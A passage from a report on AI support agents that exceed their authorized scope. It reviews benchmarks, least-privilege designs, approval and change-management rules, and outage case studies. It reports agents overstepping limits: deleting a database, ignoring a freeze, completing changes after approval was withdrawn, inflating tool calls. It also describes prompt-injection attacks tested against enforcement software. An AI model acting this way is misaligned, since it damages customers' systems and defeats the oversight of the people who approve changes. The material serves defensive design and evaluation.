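How often an agent exceeds its scope also depends on the model. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can finish only by leaving the agreed scope, so the right result is to stop short. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed in scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, and was also 10 points better at the hacking itself. A more capable model can therefore stay in scope more often, though AuthorizationBench shows that capability alone doesn't guarantee it.

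### What happens when the prompt states the scope

While building their benchmark, Qu and colleagues noticed that telling an agent its limits in the prompt can hide its tendency to overstep. They wrote two versions of 76 hand-picked scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph headed "Scope of consent" that set out what the agent was allowed to touch. Without that paragraph, the share of scenarios in which the agent overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

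The researchers treat this as a flaw in how people test agents. If the prompt spells out the boundary, the test shows only that an agent can follow a list, not that it can work out the boundary itself. For a support provider, the same result looks more like a simple remedy, since a ticket form or standing instruction could state the scope every time.

The remedy's effectiveness is uncertain. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios at random, including the phrasing and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results from the small hand-picked set were also unstable, and one of them was 21.1% in one batch and 6.6% in another. The benchmark also overcounts oversteps somewhat. When people re-checked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the oversteps the rules flagged were false alarms, all from a single type of scenario.

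### OverAct and the literal reading of a request

AuthorizationBench, ScopeBench and the coding-agent benchmark test mainly for actions that plainly go too far. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) sets a much stricter standard. It defines the authorized scope as the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal request. If a customer asks a banking agent to "check my balance", one call to the balance tool is in scope, but looking up recent transactions as well is not, however relevant they might be.

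The researchers score inflation by dividing the number of tools the agent called by the number it needed, so 1.0 means no inflation and 2.0 means twice as many tools as necessary. They wrote 720 requests across eight domains, including banking, healthcare and HR systems, with six tools in each. All seven models they tested averaged above 1.0, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model, which makes its low score less impressive.

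The user's phrasing had the largest effect on how many unnecessary tool calls agents made. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all needing the same tools. Precise requests led to almost no unnecessary calls, while vague ones led to 2.7 times as many calls as the task needed.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why agents call unneeded tools. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the user needs a tool, and leaving out a needed tool is *r* times as bad as calling an unneeded one. To minimise expected harm, the agent should call any tool whose chance of being needed is above 1/(1 + *r*). If omissions are nine times as bad, the threshold is one in ten, and the agent will call many tools that turn out to be unnecessary. A vague request raises the chance for many tools at once, so more of them pass the threshold. The researchers present this explanation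 as a way to organise their results, not as a proven account of what happens inside a model. It fits another of their findings, that changing the amount of randomness in the model's output made no measurable difference.

People who judged 340 of the excess calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The wanted share was 15.6% for vague requests and zero for precise ones. Holding agents to the literal request is therefore strict but defensible, even though people often want more than they say. Someone who asks for a balance, for example, may be about to ask why it is so low. However, the judges were outsiders, not the customers whose accounts were being read.

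The objection carries more weight in technical support than in banking. A requester who reports that email is slow hasn't named any tool, and an agent that read a single log and stopped would be useless. Diagnosis requires looking at things that turn out not to matter. This justifies reading widely, but not changing things widely. A requester who would be glad that the agent checked the firewall might be unhappy if it also reconfigured it.

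The same experiments tested some remedies. When the prompt listed exactly the tools that a request needed, inflation disappeared (0.96) and the agents still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the list included a few spare tools, the agents used them, roughly in proportion to how many there were. Asking an agent to justify each planned call made matters slightly worse, because it found a reason for every call. Telling it to review its plan and remove calls that the request didn't support cut inflation from 2.28 to 1.74 on the less precise requests.

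### Customer support under a written policy

At a support desk, unlike in these tests, the requester keeps talking and the agent must follow a written policy. A family of benchmarks from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, covers both conditions. The original, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to play a customer with a hidden goal. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a shop's or an airline's database. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy doesn't allow this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

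At the end of each run, a program compares the database with the one outcome that the policy permits. A run fails if the agent issues an unrequested refund or omits a required one. This scoring is simple and objective, but it doesn't show whether a failure came from overstepping or incompetence. It also misses some oversteps. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters to anyone using the scores to judge whether an agent respects authorization.

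The version closest to a help desk is *τ²-Bench* (2025), which added telecom troubleshooting. The agent can look up the customer's account, which the simulated customer can't see, but only the customer can operate the phone. The agent therefore has to find the fault partly by telling the customer what to try, such as switching airplane mode on or off. Much of real support works this way, and an agent that gives bad advice can do the same damage as one that runs a bad command.

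### Reliability over many tries

One success is little evidence that an agent will reliably handle the same kind of request thousands of times. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

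To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task several times and calculates the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are all successes, so pass^2 is 62%. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works. For the same ten runs, pass@2 is 98%. That measure suits someone who can test several drafts and keep the best, but not a customer whose firewall the agent is editing, because the agent gets only one attempt.

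The drop from 0.9 to 0.43 assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. If it always succeeded on nine tasks and always failed on the tenth, its average and its pass^8 would both be 0.9. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their AuthorizationBench tasks three times with every combination of model and harness. Agents finished within scope in 75.7% of individual runs, and they did so in all three runs 63.6% of the time. If failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 43%, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which a provider may be able to find by testing. But in 24.3% of the pairings of agent and task, the agent overstepped at least once in three tries, and a single test would have missed some of those.

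Scores have risen sharply since 2024, when GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task on all eight tries, was about 25% in the shop. By spring 2026, Sierra's *τ-Voice* reported that the best text models scored about 85% on a single try. Voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. On the telecom tasks, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, which collects published results, lists an accuracy of 88.1% from June 2026.

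Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the early failures. Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra included corrections in the next edition, *τ³-Bench*, which Sierra researcher Barres dates to March 2026. On a cleaned-up set of airline tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 80.8% accuracy whose results were less repeatable from run to run than those of an agent with 32.1% accuracy. An agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

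Agents do much worse when the policy is long. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a banking help desk whose rules are spread over about 700 linked documents, and the best models solved around 25.5% of the tasks on a single try. A later figure in Sierra's *τ-Knowledge* post implies about 37%. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty, since the best models reached only about 40% even when the testers put the necessary documents into the prompt (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). Most companies' support rules look more like the 700 documents than the single page in the original test, so the scores in the eighties are probably a poor guide to how well an agent would follow those rules.

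### What agents do in real use

All of these numbers come from deliberately difficult tests. The best evidence on ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

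These figures are reassuring but rough. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. A human who was involved may also have approved something without understanding it, as happened at DataTalks.Club. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and customer service made up no more than a few percent. The study also did not assess whether anyone had authorized the actions, so the 0.8% can't be compared directly with AuthorizationBench's 19.2%.

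Anthropic also could look only at single calls, not at the sequence each belonged to. At DataTalks.Club, for example, the step that replaced the state file would have looked harmless by itself.

The 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample that were irreversible still came to about 8,000. Suppose a provider's support agents handle 10,000 tickets a month and make ten tool calls on each. At the same rate, they would take about 800 irreversible actions a month. Most would be messages that somebody wanted sent, but if one in a hundred was a mistake, there would be eight irreversible mistakes a month. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst of them would be, and the deletion at PocketOS took only a single call.

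## Which powers should the agent hold at all?

A single call deleted the PocketOS database, so a provider has to decide in advance which calls its support agent can make. The standard advice is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models. It names three causes: tools that do more than the job requires, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without checks.

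### Five places to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and separates least privilege into five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data the tool returns, and what a sub-agent inherits.

An agent that handles passwords and printers has no use for a firewall tool, so the provider can leave that tool out. Removing a tool achieves little, though, if another tool can do the same thing. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and worked out which ones three coding agents could bring about in different modes. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the ordinary file-editing tool, but the agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes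 as in its building mode because it kept a command line. Gemini CLI's planning mode also removes the command line, and that agent could bring about only 76. A provider should therefore check which outcomes an agent can bring about, rather than just count its tools.

The tools an agent needs also change during a ticket. An agent investigating a slow network needs to read logs, but it doesn't need permission to change anything until it has a diagnosis. Agents don't reliably pick the weaker tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a weaker one would have worked. On a support desk, that might mean rebooting a server when restarting one service would fix the fault.

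The limits on an agent have to cover the arguments it passes to a tool, such as an account name, as well as the tool itself. Resetting the requester's own password is fairly safe, but resetting the finance director's password for someone else is dangerous. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers control which tools a model gets, but none checks the arguments in each call by default.

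To find out why somebody can't log in, an agent needs that account's recent error codes, and the software that answers its query can leave out other data, such as a month of everyone's sign-ins with locations. Reads that are harmless separately can still reveal something private when combined. Login times, a calendar and a few old tickets might together show that a colleague is on sick leave. Surapani and colleagues count limits on this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

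If the agent passes log analysis to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should be able to read those logs and nothing more. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated 2,000 such hand-overs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with a copy of the main agent's token, but only 1.5 on average with a token narrowed to its subtask. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of control, and the result is nearly true by definition, since a copied token carries all the original's permissions. Their survey of existing products is more informative. It found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen all leave the narrowing to the developer.

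A provider that reviews permissions one at a time can miss those that create further permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Help desks routinely add people to groups and reset credentials, so the provider should treat resetting the payroll manager's password as carefully as direct access to the payroll system.

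### Service account or delegated rights

Suppose a contractor without permission to open a folder of supplier contracts asks the support agent to send her the latest one. Whether the agent can do so depends on whose access rights it uses.

Many agents have a service account, which belongs to a program and not to a person:

1. The contractor signs in to the support chat and asks for the file.
2. The agent calls the file server using its own account, which can read every folder because any folder might need repair.
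3. The server checks the agent's account and returns the file.
4. The agent sends the file to the contractor. The server's log names only the agent.

This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The agent might notice the problem, but the contracts stay secret only if it does.

The alternative is a delegated token, which lets the agent act with the requester's rights:

1. The contractor signs in through the company's identity system.
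2. That system exchanges her sign-in for a short-lived token, which names her as the person and the agent as the program acting for her.
3. The agent presents the token to the file server.
4. The server checks the contractor's rights and refuses. Its log names both of them.

The agent can now correctly tell her that nothing is broken and that she needs to ask the folder's owner for access.

Delegating a user's rights to the agent fails when people contact support about things they have no right to do themselves, as they often do. Someone who is locked out can't sign in to delegate anything, and an ordinary employee who reports that email is down has no right to restart the mail server. Delegation can also give the agent too much power. If a network administrator asks for help with a printer, a token carrying all her rights would give the agent control of the network. Tokens are also imprecise.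 Surapani and colleagues note that a typical permission in OAuth, the usual standard for them, can allow reading files without specifying which documents, for what task, or who may receive the contents.

A workable compromise is to let the agent keep its own account but send each call through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the customer's systems. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking every call against a written policy, with the identities of both the agent and the original user attached. The policy can then let an employee request a repair that she isn't allowed to perform herself, such as unlocking her own account. The provider can give the agent a tool that unlocks only the account of the person on the ticket, so the agent never needs general control of the staff directory. This assumes that the gateway has reliable proof of who is asking.

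Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the design to the risk. Narrow tokens would be enough for low-risk reads, and a gateway would check ordinary changes. Deletions and permission changes would need fresh approval from a person with authority over them. This seems better for a help desk than a single design, although the provider would have to maintain three mechanisms.

### One customer, one ticket, a limited time

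If a managed-service company's agent uses one administrator account for hundreds of customers, a wrong server name in one customer's ticket can lead the agent to change another customer's server. The company can prevent this by creating separate credentials for each customer and starting each session with only the credentials for the customer on the ticket. The agent's memory and its index of old cases also need to be separated by customer, because a useful fix from one customer's ticket may include that customer's passwords.

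Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. But the PocketOS agent found its credential in a file, so controlling which credentials the provider issues is not enough. The provider can also block the agent's network connections to everything except the gateway. The customer can bind each token to the program that received it, so that no other program can use a stray copy.

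The agent's powers can also be limited in time. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends granting access for one session at a time, with the least privilege needed to complete the task. For a support agent, a ticket is a natural session. The agent could get read access to the affected server when the ticket opens, gain the power to change one setting for an hour if a repair is approved, and lose both when the ticket closes. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

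An expiry time only approximates the end of a job. A token can remain valid after the ticket is closed, or expire while the agent is halfway through moving a mailbox. Issuing and renewing narrow, short-lived access also takes more infrastructure, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists more complicated workflows and less agent autonomy among the drawbacks.

Some cloud companies let customers control access to their data. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval both predate AI support agents and apply to the companies' own support staff. When an engineer needs to see a customer's data to solve a case, the request goes to an approver the customer has chosen. The engineer gets access for a limited period if the approver agrees, and the request expires if nobody answers. Both products make exceptions, including for some emergencies and legal demands.

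The same arrangement would suit an AI agent that needs to open a customer's production database, but it would be a nuisance for password resets, which would have to wait until somebody answered. A customer should also ask whether the arrangement covers the provider's AI agents, because a rule written for human engineers may exempt automated access.

### When approval ends before the work does

A manager might approve a contractor's access to a shared drive, but then the contract ends and the manager withdraws the approval while the agent is looking up the drive and preparing the change. The drive hasn't changed, so a check on only the drive passes and the contractor gets access.

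*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security notices from three agent products in which an action didn't match its approval. In five, the approval survived a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product later ran a rewritten version of it. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval had never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern a single product, so they don't show how common the problem is. Grigorev's accident at DataTalks.Club was similar, because the state file changed before the command that depended on it ran.

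Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that made lasting changes to test services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Once the agent had taken its first step to prepare or make the change, Santos-Grueiro either withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent got no signal, a plain notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority.

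| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's filters blocked some of its runs as possible cyber misuse. The "no signal" column is also a harsher test than it looks, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

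Notices of a change in approval worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but it helped much less with models that rarely used it. Providers should therefore notify the agent when an approval changes instead of relying on it to check.

Notifying an agent that an approval has ended cannot help if the approval ends after the agent's last chance to react. LangChain has a feature that pauses an agent while a person reviews a proposed action, then runs the stored action when the approval arrives, without giving the model another turn. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of this feature, facts changed during the pause and all 28 resulting writes went through without authority. Checks he added outside the model blocked all 28 in matching runs.

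Checking again just before the write leaves a smaller gap of the same kind. In another test, one service held the approvals and another held the records. A program that rechecked both still applied every change whose approval ended after the recheck. The service that makes the change therefore has to confirm that it is still authorized and write it in one indivisible step, which databases already support. If another service holds the approvals, it can issue a single-use pass for that exact change, valid for perhaps a second. A withdrawal during that second may come too late, but this risk is much smaller than that of leaving an approval usable all afternoon.

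The checks refused no valid writes in the undisturbed runs of the 18 tasks, but they did refuse harmless ones elsewhere. When a rule tied an approval to every field of a record, an edit to a field the agent had never read canceled the approval. When sixteen processes tried to update one record at once, only one succeeded, because its update made the other fifteen approvals out of date. Support tickets change constantly as people add comments, so a rule like this should depend only on the fields that matter to the decision. Santos-Grueiro ran each of the 18 tasks once per condition, on services built for the purpose, so the table is not a forecast for a real help desk.

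### What enforcement software costs in useful work

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, so a support version might allow "restart service" only when the service is the backup job. The software blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each update allows anything new. Updates that only tighten the rules take effect at once, but those that loosen them need approval.

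Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even with automatic approval of every update that loosened the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates loosened the rules, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

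They also tested a cruder defence that picks a set of tools at the start and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work, because it could only forbid a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

Researchers disagree about how much legitimate work Progent blocks. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, compared their own system with published results for Progent and found that Progent clearly reduced task completion. AgenTRIM keeps all read-only tools available. When the agent sets out to change something, AgenTRIM exposes only the tools required for that change, and a second model judges each call. Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks than with no protection, at about 1.85 times the delay and twice the cost.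 Each team has a stake in its own system, so a provider would do better to measure blocked work on its own past tickets.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses software rather than a model to calculate the smallest set of existing OAuth permissions that covers the agent's plan. It asks the user to approve any new permissions and keeps the credentials away from the agent. This added only 1–7% to response times. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%. The approvals can burden users, who had to confirm 18–60% of requests in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also can't prevent misuse of a permission once it's granted, so an agent allowed to send Slack messages can usually send them to anyone in the workspace.

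The attack figures are weak evidence about innocent overstepping, which was the more common kind in AuthorizationBench. If a user asks an agent to get backups running again, a model writing Progent's rules might well include permission to free some disk space. The agent could then delete last year's backups even if the software enforced the rules perfectly.

### The model's judgment or software around it

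Security researchers mostly want the agent's limits enforced by software outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for an attacker to search for, and that nobody can prove it will always follow a policy. Dantuluri and Sundi propose a stricter test, under which even an agent completely controlled by an attacker should be unable to exceed its delegated authority. A model's refusal also leaves no dependable record of which rule it applied. OWASP likewise tells developers to enforce authorization in the systems that receive the agent's calls rather than let the model decide. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside it.

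The best argument for relying on judgment is that software can enforce only what somebody has specified. Support requests are vague, and whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts that no rule mentions, such as whether a file is the only copy. Surapani and colleagues point out that when a rule depends on the purpose of a request or the sensitivity of a document, the software may have to get those facts from the same model it is supposed to control. Strict rules also block legitimate repairs, and staff who are refused too often tend to ask for broader permissions.

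A model's judgment can also improve. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to prefer weaker tools, tolerate temporary failures, and seek more power only as a last resort. In the Progent tests, Claude Sonnet 4 let through 6.8% of attacks with no added protection and 0.5% with Progent.

Few people on either side would rely on software limits or the agent's judgment alone, but they disagree over which should take precedence. For a support agent, the argument for software is stronger wherever the limit is easy to state. The provider knows which customer the ticket belongs to, which systems that customer has placed under support, and when the approval expires, and none of these should depend on how a model reads a conversation. Choosing between permitted repairs depends more on judgment. Software can prevent the agent from deleting anything in the backup folder and leave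 that to people, but if the provider lets the agent clear old files there to free up a full disk, only the agent's judgment protects last year's data.

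## What does change management already require, and what carries over to an AI agent?

Skilled people with legitimate access also break live systems, so IT departments had rules for changing those systems long before AI agents arrived. They call this change management, and much of it follows ITIL, a body of guidance that a British government agency developed in the 1980s. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* cites an estimate from ITIL's owner that at least 90% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted ITIL.

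According to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, ITIL 4 defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. Most repairs are changes under this definition, but reading a log is not.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

A standard change is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented procedure. Someone assesses and approves this type of change once, and staff can then repeat it without seeking approval again. Atlassian, which sells software for support desks and development teams, gives the examples of adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one.

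Each normal change must be assessed individually, in proportion to its risk, and approved by a change authority, the person or group entitled to do so. BMC, another software vendor, says this can be a team, a manager, a board, a customer or a regulator. For high-impact changes, the authority may consult a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposals. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university guide, says ITIL 4 encourages organisations to rely less on central approval and more on peer review and automated tests.

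An emergency change, such as a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using, can't wait for the usual steps. A smaller group approves it quickly, and most of the paperwork comes later.

Suppose a company wants to install new software on the network switch that connects its twenty wireless access points. The switch has to restart, so this is a normal change. The steps below broadly follow ITU Online's *Change Management ITIL*, a training company's guide:

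1. **Request.** A network engineer opens a record that states what will change, why, who asked for it, the expected result and the preferred time.
2. **Risk assessment.** The engineer and a colleague work out who will lose their connection, whether the phones depend on the switch, and how to reinstall the old software.
3. **Approval.** The head of networks, who is the change authority here, agrees to the plan.
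4. **Scheduled window.** They choose Sunday at six in the morning, when the office is empty and nobody else is changing the network.
5. **Test.** The engineer tries the new software on a spare switch.
6. **Implementation.** On Sunday the engineer saves the current settings, installs the software and checks that all twenty access points reconnect. If they haven't by seven, the engineer puts the old software back.
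7. **Review.** The team compares the result with the plan and closes the record.

### What NIST requires

US federal standards require much the same. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the catalogue's controls on changing systems in *Configuration Management (CM)*. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposal for its effects on security and privacy, document the decision, implement the approved changes, and keep records of them.

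Some related controls and additions to CM-3 are especially relevant to an agent:

- **CM-3(1)** calls for software that blocks a change until the designated people approve it.
- **CM-3(2)** requires the organisation to test a change before finalising it.
- **CM-3(8)** restricts changes in circumstances that the organisation chooses, which could include a freeze.
- **CM-5(4)** requires dual authorization for changes to chosen parts of a system.

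AC-5, from another part of the catalogue, covers separation of duties. The organisation identifies duties that different people should hold, such as writing a change and approving it, and sets access rights to match.

FedRAMP's baselines include the automatic block only for the most demanding class of service, and don't include CM-3(8) or CM-5(4) for any class. A provider could therefore meet the baseline for a less demanding class while relying on staff to remember to wait for approval. That is a poor arrangement for an agent, as the unenforced freeze at Replit showed.

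NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (SP 800-128) explains how to put change control into practice. According to a third-party summary, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, an organisation can make an emergency change without the board's routine review, but must then document the change, analyse its security impact and have the board ratify it within a set time.

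### Atlassian, April 2022

On 5 April 2022, Atlassian accidentally deleted the sites of 775 customers, even though its engineers had followed the company's change process (Atlassian, 2022). The company wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites, and one team asked another to run an existing deletion script. The requesting team supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the IDs of the app. The deletion tool accepted both kinds of ID and gave no warning.

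Atlassian had three chances to catch the mistake:

- Engineers reviewed the script, but they concentrated on which command it used and how, and didn't check the identifiers.
- They tested it in a staging environment, where the identifiers didn't exist.
- They ran it on 30 live sites, and it worked perfectly because those identifiers dated from before the mix-up.

The next run deleted 883 sites between 07:38 and 08:01, an average of one every 1.6 seconds. A customer reported a problem at 07:46, while the script was still running, but staff did not connect the report to the script until 08:53. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow.

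Atlassian had backups and lost at most five minutes of data, but it had only prepared to restore sites individually or in small numbers. Some customers waited up to 14 days. The script had also deleted contact details and site addresses, so most of these customers could not file a support ticket in the normal way.

Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions and promised to try future ones on its own sites first, then on gradually larger groups of customers. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had also reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions.

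### Cloudflare, February 2026

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies, some of which bring their own blocks of internet addresses. Cloudflare announces these blocks to other networks so that traffic can reach them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the company mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, making some customers' services unreachable.

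Staff had been removing blocks by hand when customers asked. As part of a campaign to make changes safer, engineers wrote a program to do this automatically. The program was supposed to regularly fetch a list of blocks awaiting deletion and delete them. But its request named the "awaiting deletion" filter without giving it a value. The server treated the filter as missing and returned every block, so the program began deleting them all.

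Cloudflare had reviewed and tested the process a customer would follow to remove a block, and it worked. The tests did not cover the program making changes without a customer's input. A provider could easily leave the same gap with a support agent by testing it only on requests that people type and then letting it respond to automatic alarms.

The program started at 17:56 and worked through the list gradually, so three quarters of the blocks were still in place when an engineer stopped it at 18:46. At the same pace, it would have removed the rest in about two and a half hours. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the impact times in its timeline, 17:56 to 23:03, are 5 hours and 7 minutes apart. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker, an automatic stop for changes that happen too fast or affect too much at once.

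Neither company attributes its outage to AI. In both outages, the operation was legitimate but the list of targets was wrong. Much the same happened at DataTalks.Club, where the state file had changed. Reviewers can't catch this kind of error by reading only the script. They need to see the actual targets, or at least a summary such as "delete 883 customer sites", which an Atlassian engineer would surely have questioned.

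### Do approval boards prevent failures?

After an outage like these, managers often want more senior people to approve each change. The best-known evidence against doing so comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software.

The original finding is in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, a survey with more than 9,200 responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a board, delivered changes much more slowly. Outside approval had a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes" and did not affect how quickly teams restored service. Teams that reviewed their own members' work performed better.

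Five years later, DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* reported that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval lowered the failure rate. The data also supported its suspicion that slow approval leads teams to release larger, riskier batches of changes. People who clearly understood their organisation's approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so some of the harm may come from confusing procedures.

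These findings are less conclusive than they sound. They are correlations from surveys, and organisations with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. DORA's performance measures include speed of delivery, so a slow approval step counts against a team even if it prevents accidents. The 2014 survey also found that the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice, so the lack of a clear link with boards is weak evidence about boards. DORA's 2019 report misdescribes the earlier result, stating that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would literally mean that heavier approval went with fewer failed changes.

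Puppet and CircleCI surveyed more than 2,400 people in 2020. They rated the change process as highly inefficient at 83% of firms with heavy formal approval and 9% of firms with little. But their definition of efficiency included needing only one approval and waiting less than two weeks, so the result is partly circular. A more telling result is that people in the group of firms with the most approval steps commonly approved changes without proper consideration or bypassed the process altogether.

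Forrester's *The New Change Management*, an analyst's account of another survey, reports that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but that sending every change to a board, whatever the risk, did not correlate with availability or the failure rate.

DORA's current advice, in *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 data. It recommends that a colleague review each change, that tests run automatically, and that risky changes get extra scrutiny. Boards would still coordinate teams and decide business trade-offs. The advice is sensible, but Atlassian and Cloudflare both had peer review and testing and still missed their errors. A board might well have missed them too, because its members would have known less about the details. Making the changes in smaller batches would have limited the damage even if nobody spotted the errors.

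### What an agent can take from existing practice

A provider can use a catalogue of standard changes as the list of things its agent may do alone. Atlassian mentions companies that can automate as many as 70% of their standard changes. The provider shouldn't hand over its existing catalogue unaltered, though. Whoever approved "replace a failing router with an identical one" was counting on a technician to notice if the new router wasn't identical. An entry for an agent has to spell out what a technician would know:

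- which action the agent may take, on which systems
- which facts it must check beforehand
- how it confirms that the change worked, and what it does if not
- how many times it may make the change in an hour

In the backup example, an entry for a full disk might allow the agent to delete only temporary files more than 30 days old from one named folder. Deleting last year's backups would then need separate approval. The customer should agree to the entries that affect its systems. Software outside the model should decide whether a proposed change matches an entry. If the agent classified its own changes, it could mistake a risky one for a standard one and skip the approval.

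For a normal change, the agent can propose and implement the change, but someone else must approve it. Some organisations also forbid whoever requests a change from implementing it. DORA considers approval by another member of the team sufficient, and Puppet and CircleCI add that this can often satisfy regulators if the organisation also has automated deployment, good logs and access controls. Requiring only separate approval suits an agent, which can implement an approved change quickly and record each step. However, a second copy of the same model is a questionable approver because it may share the first copy's misunderstanding.

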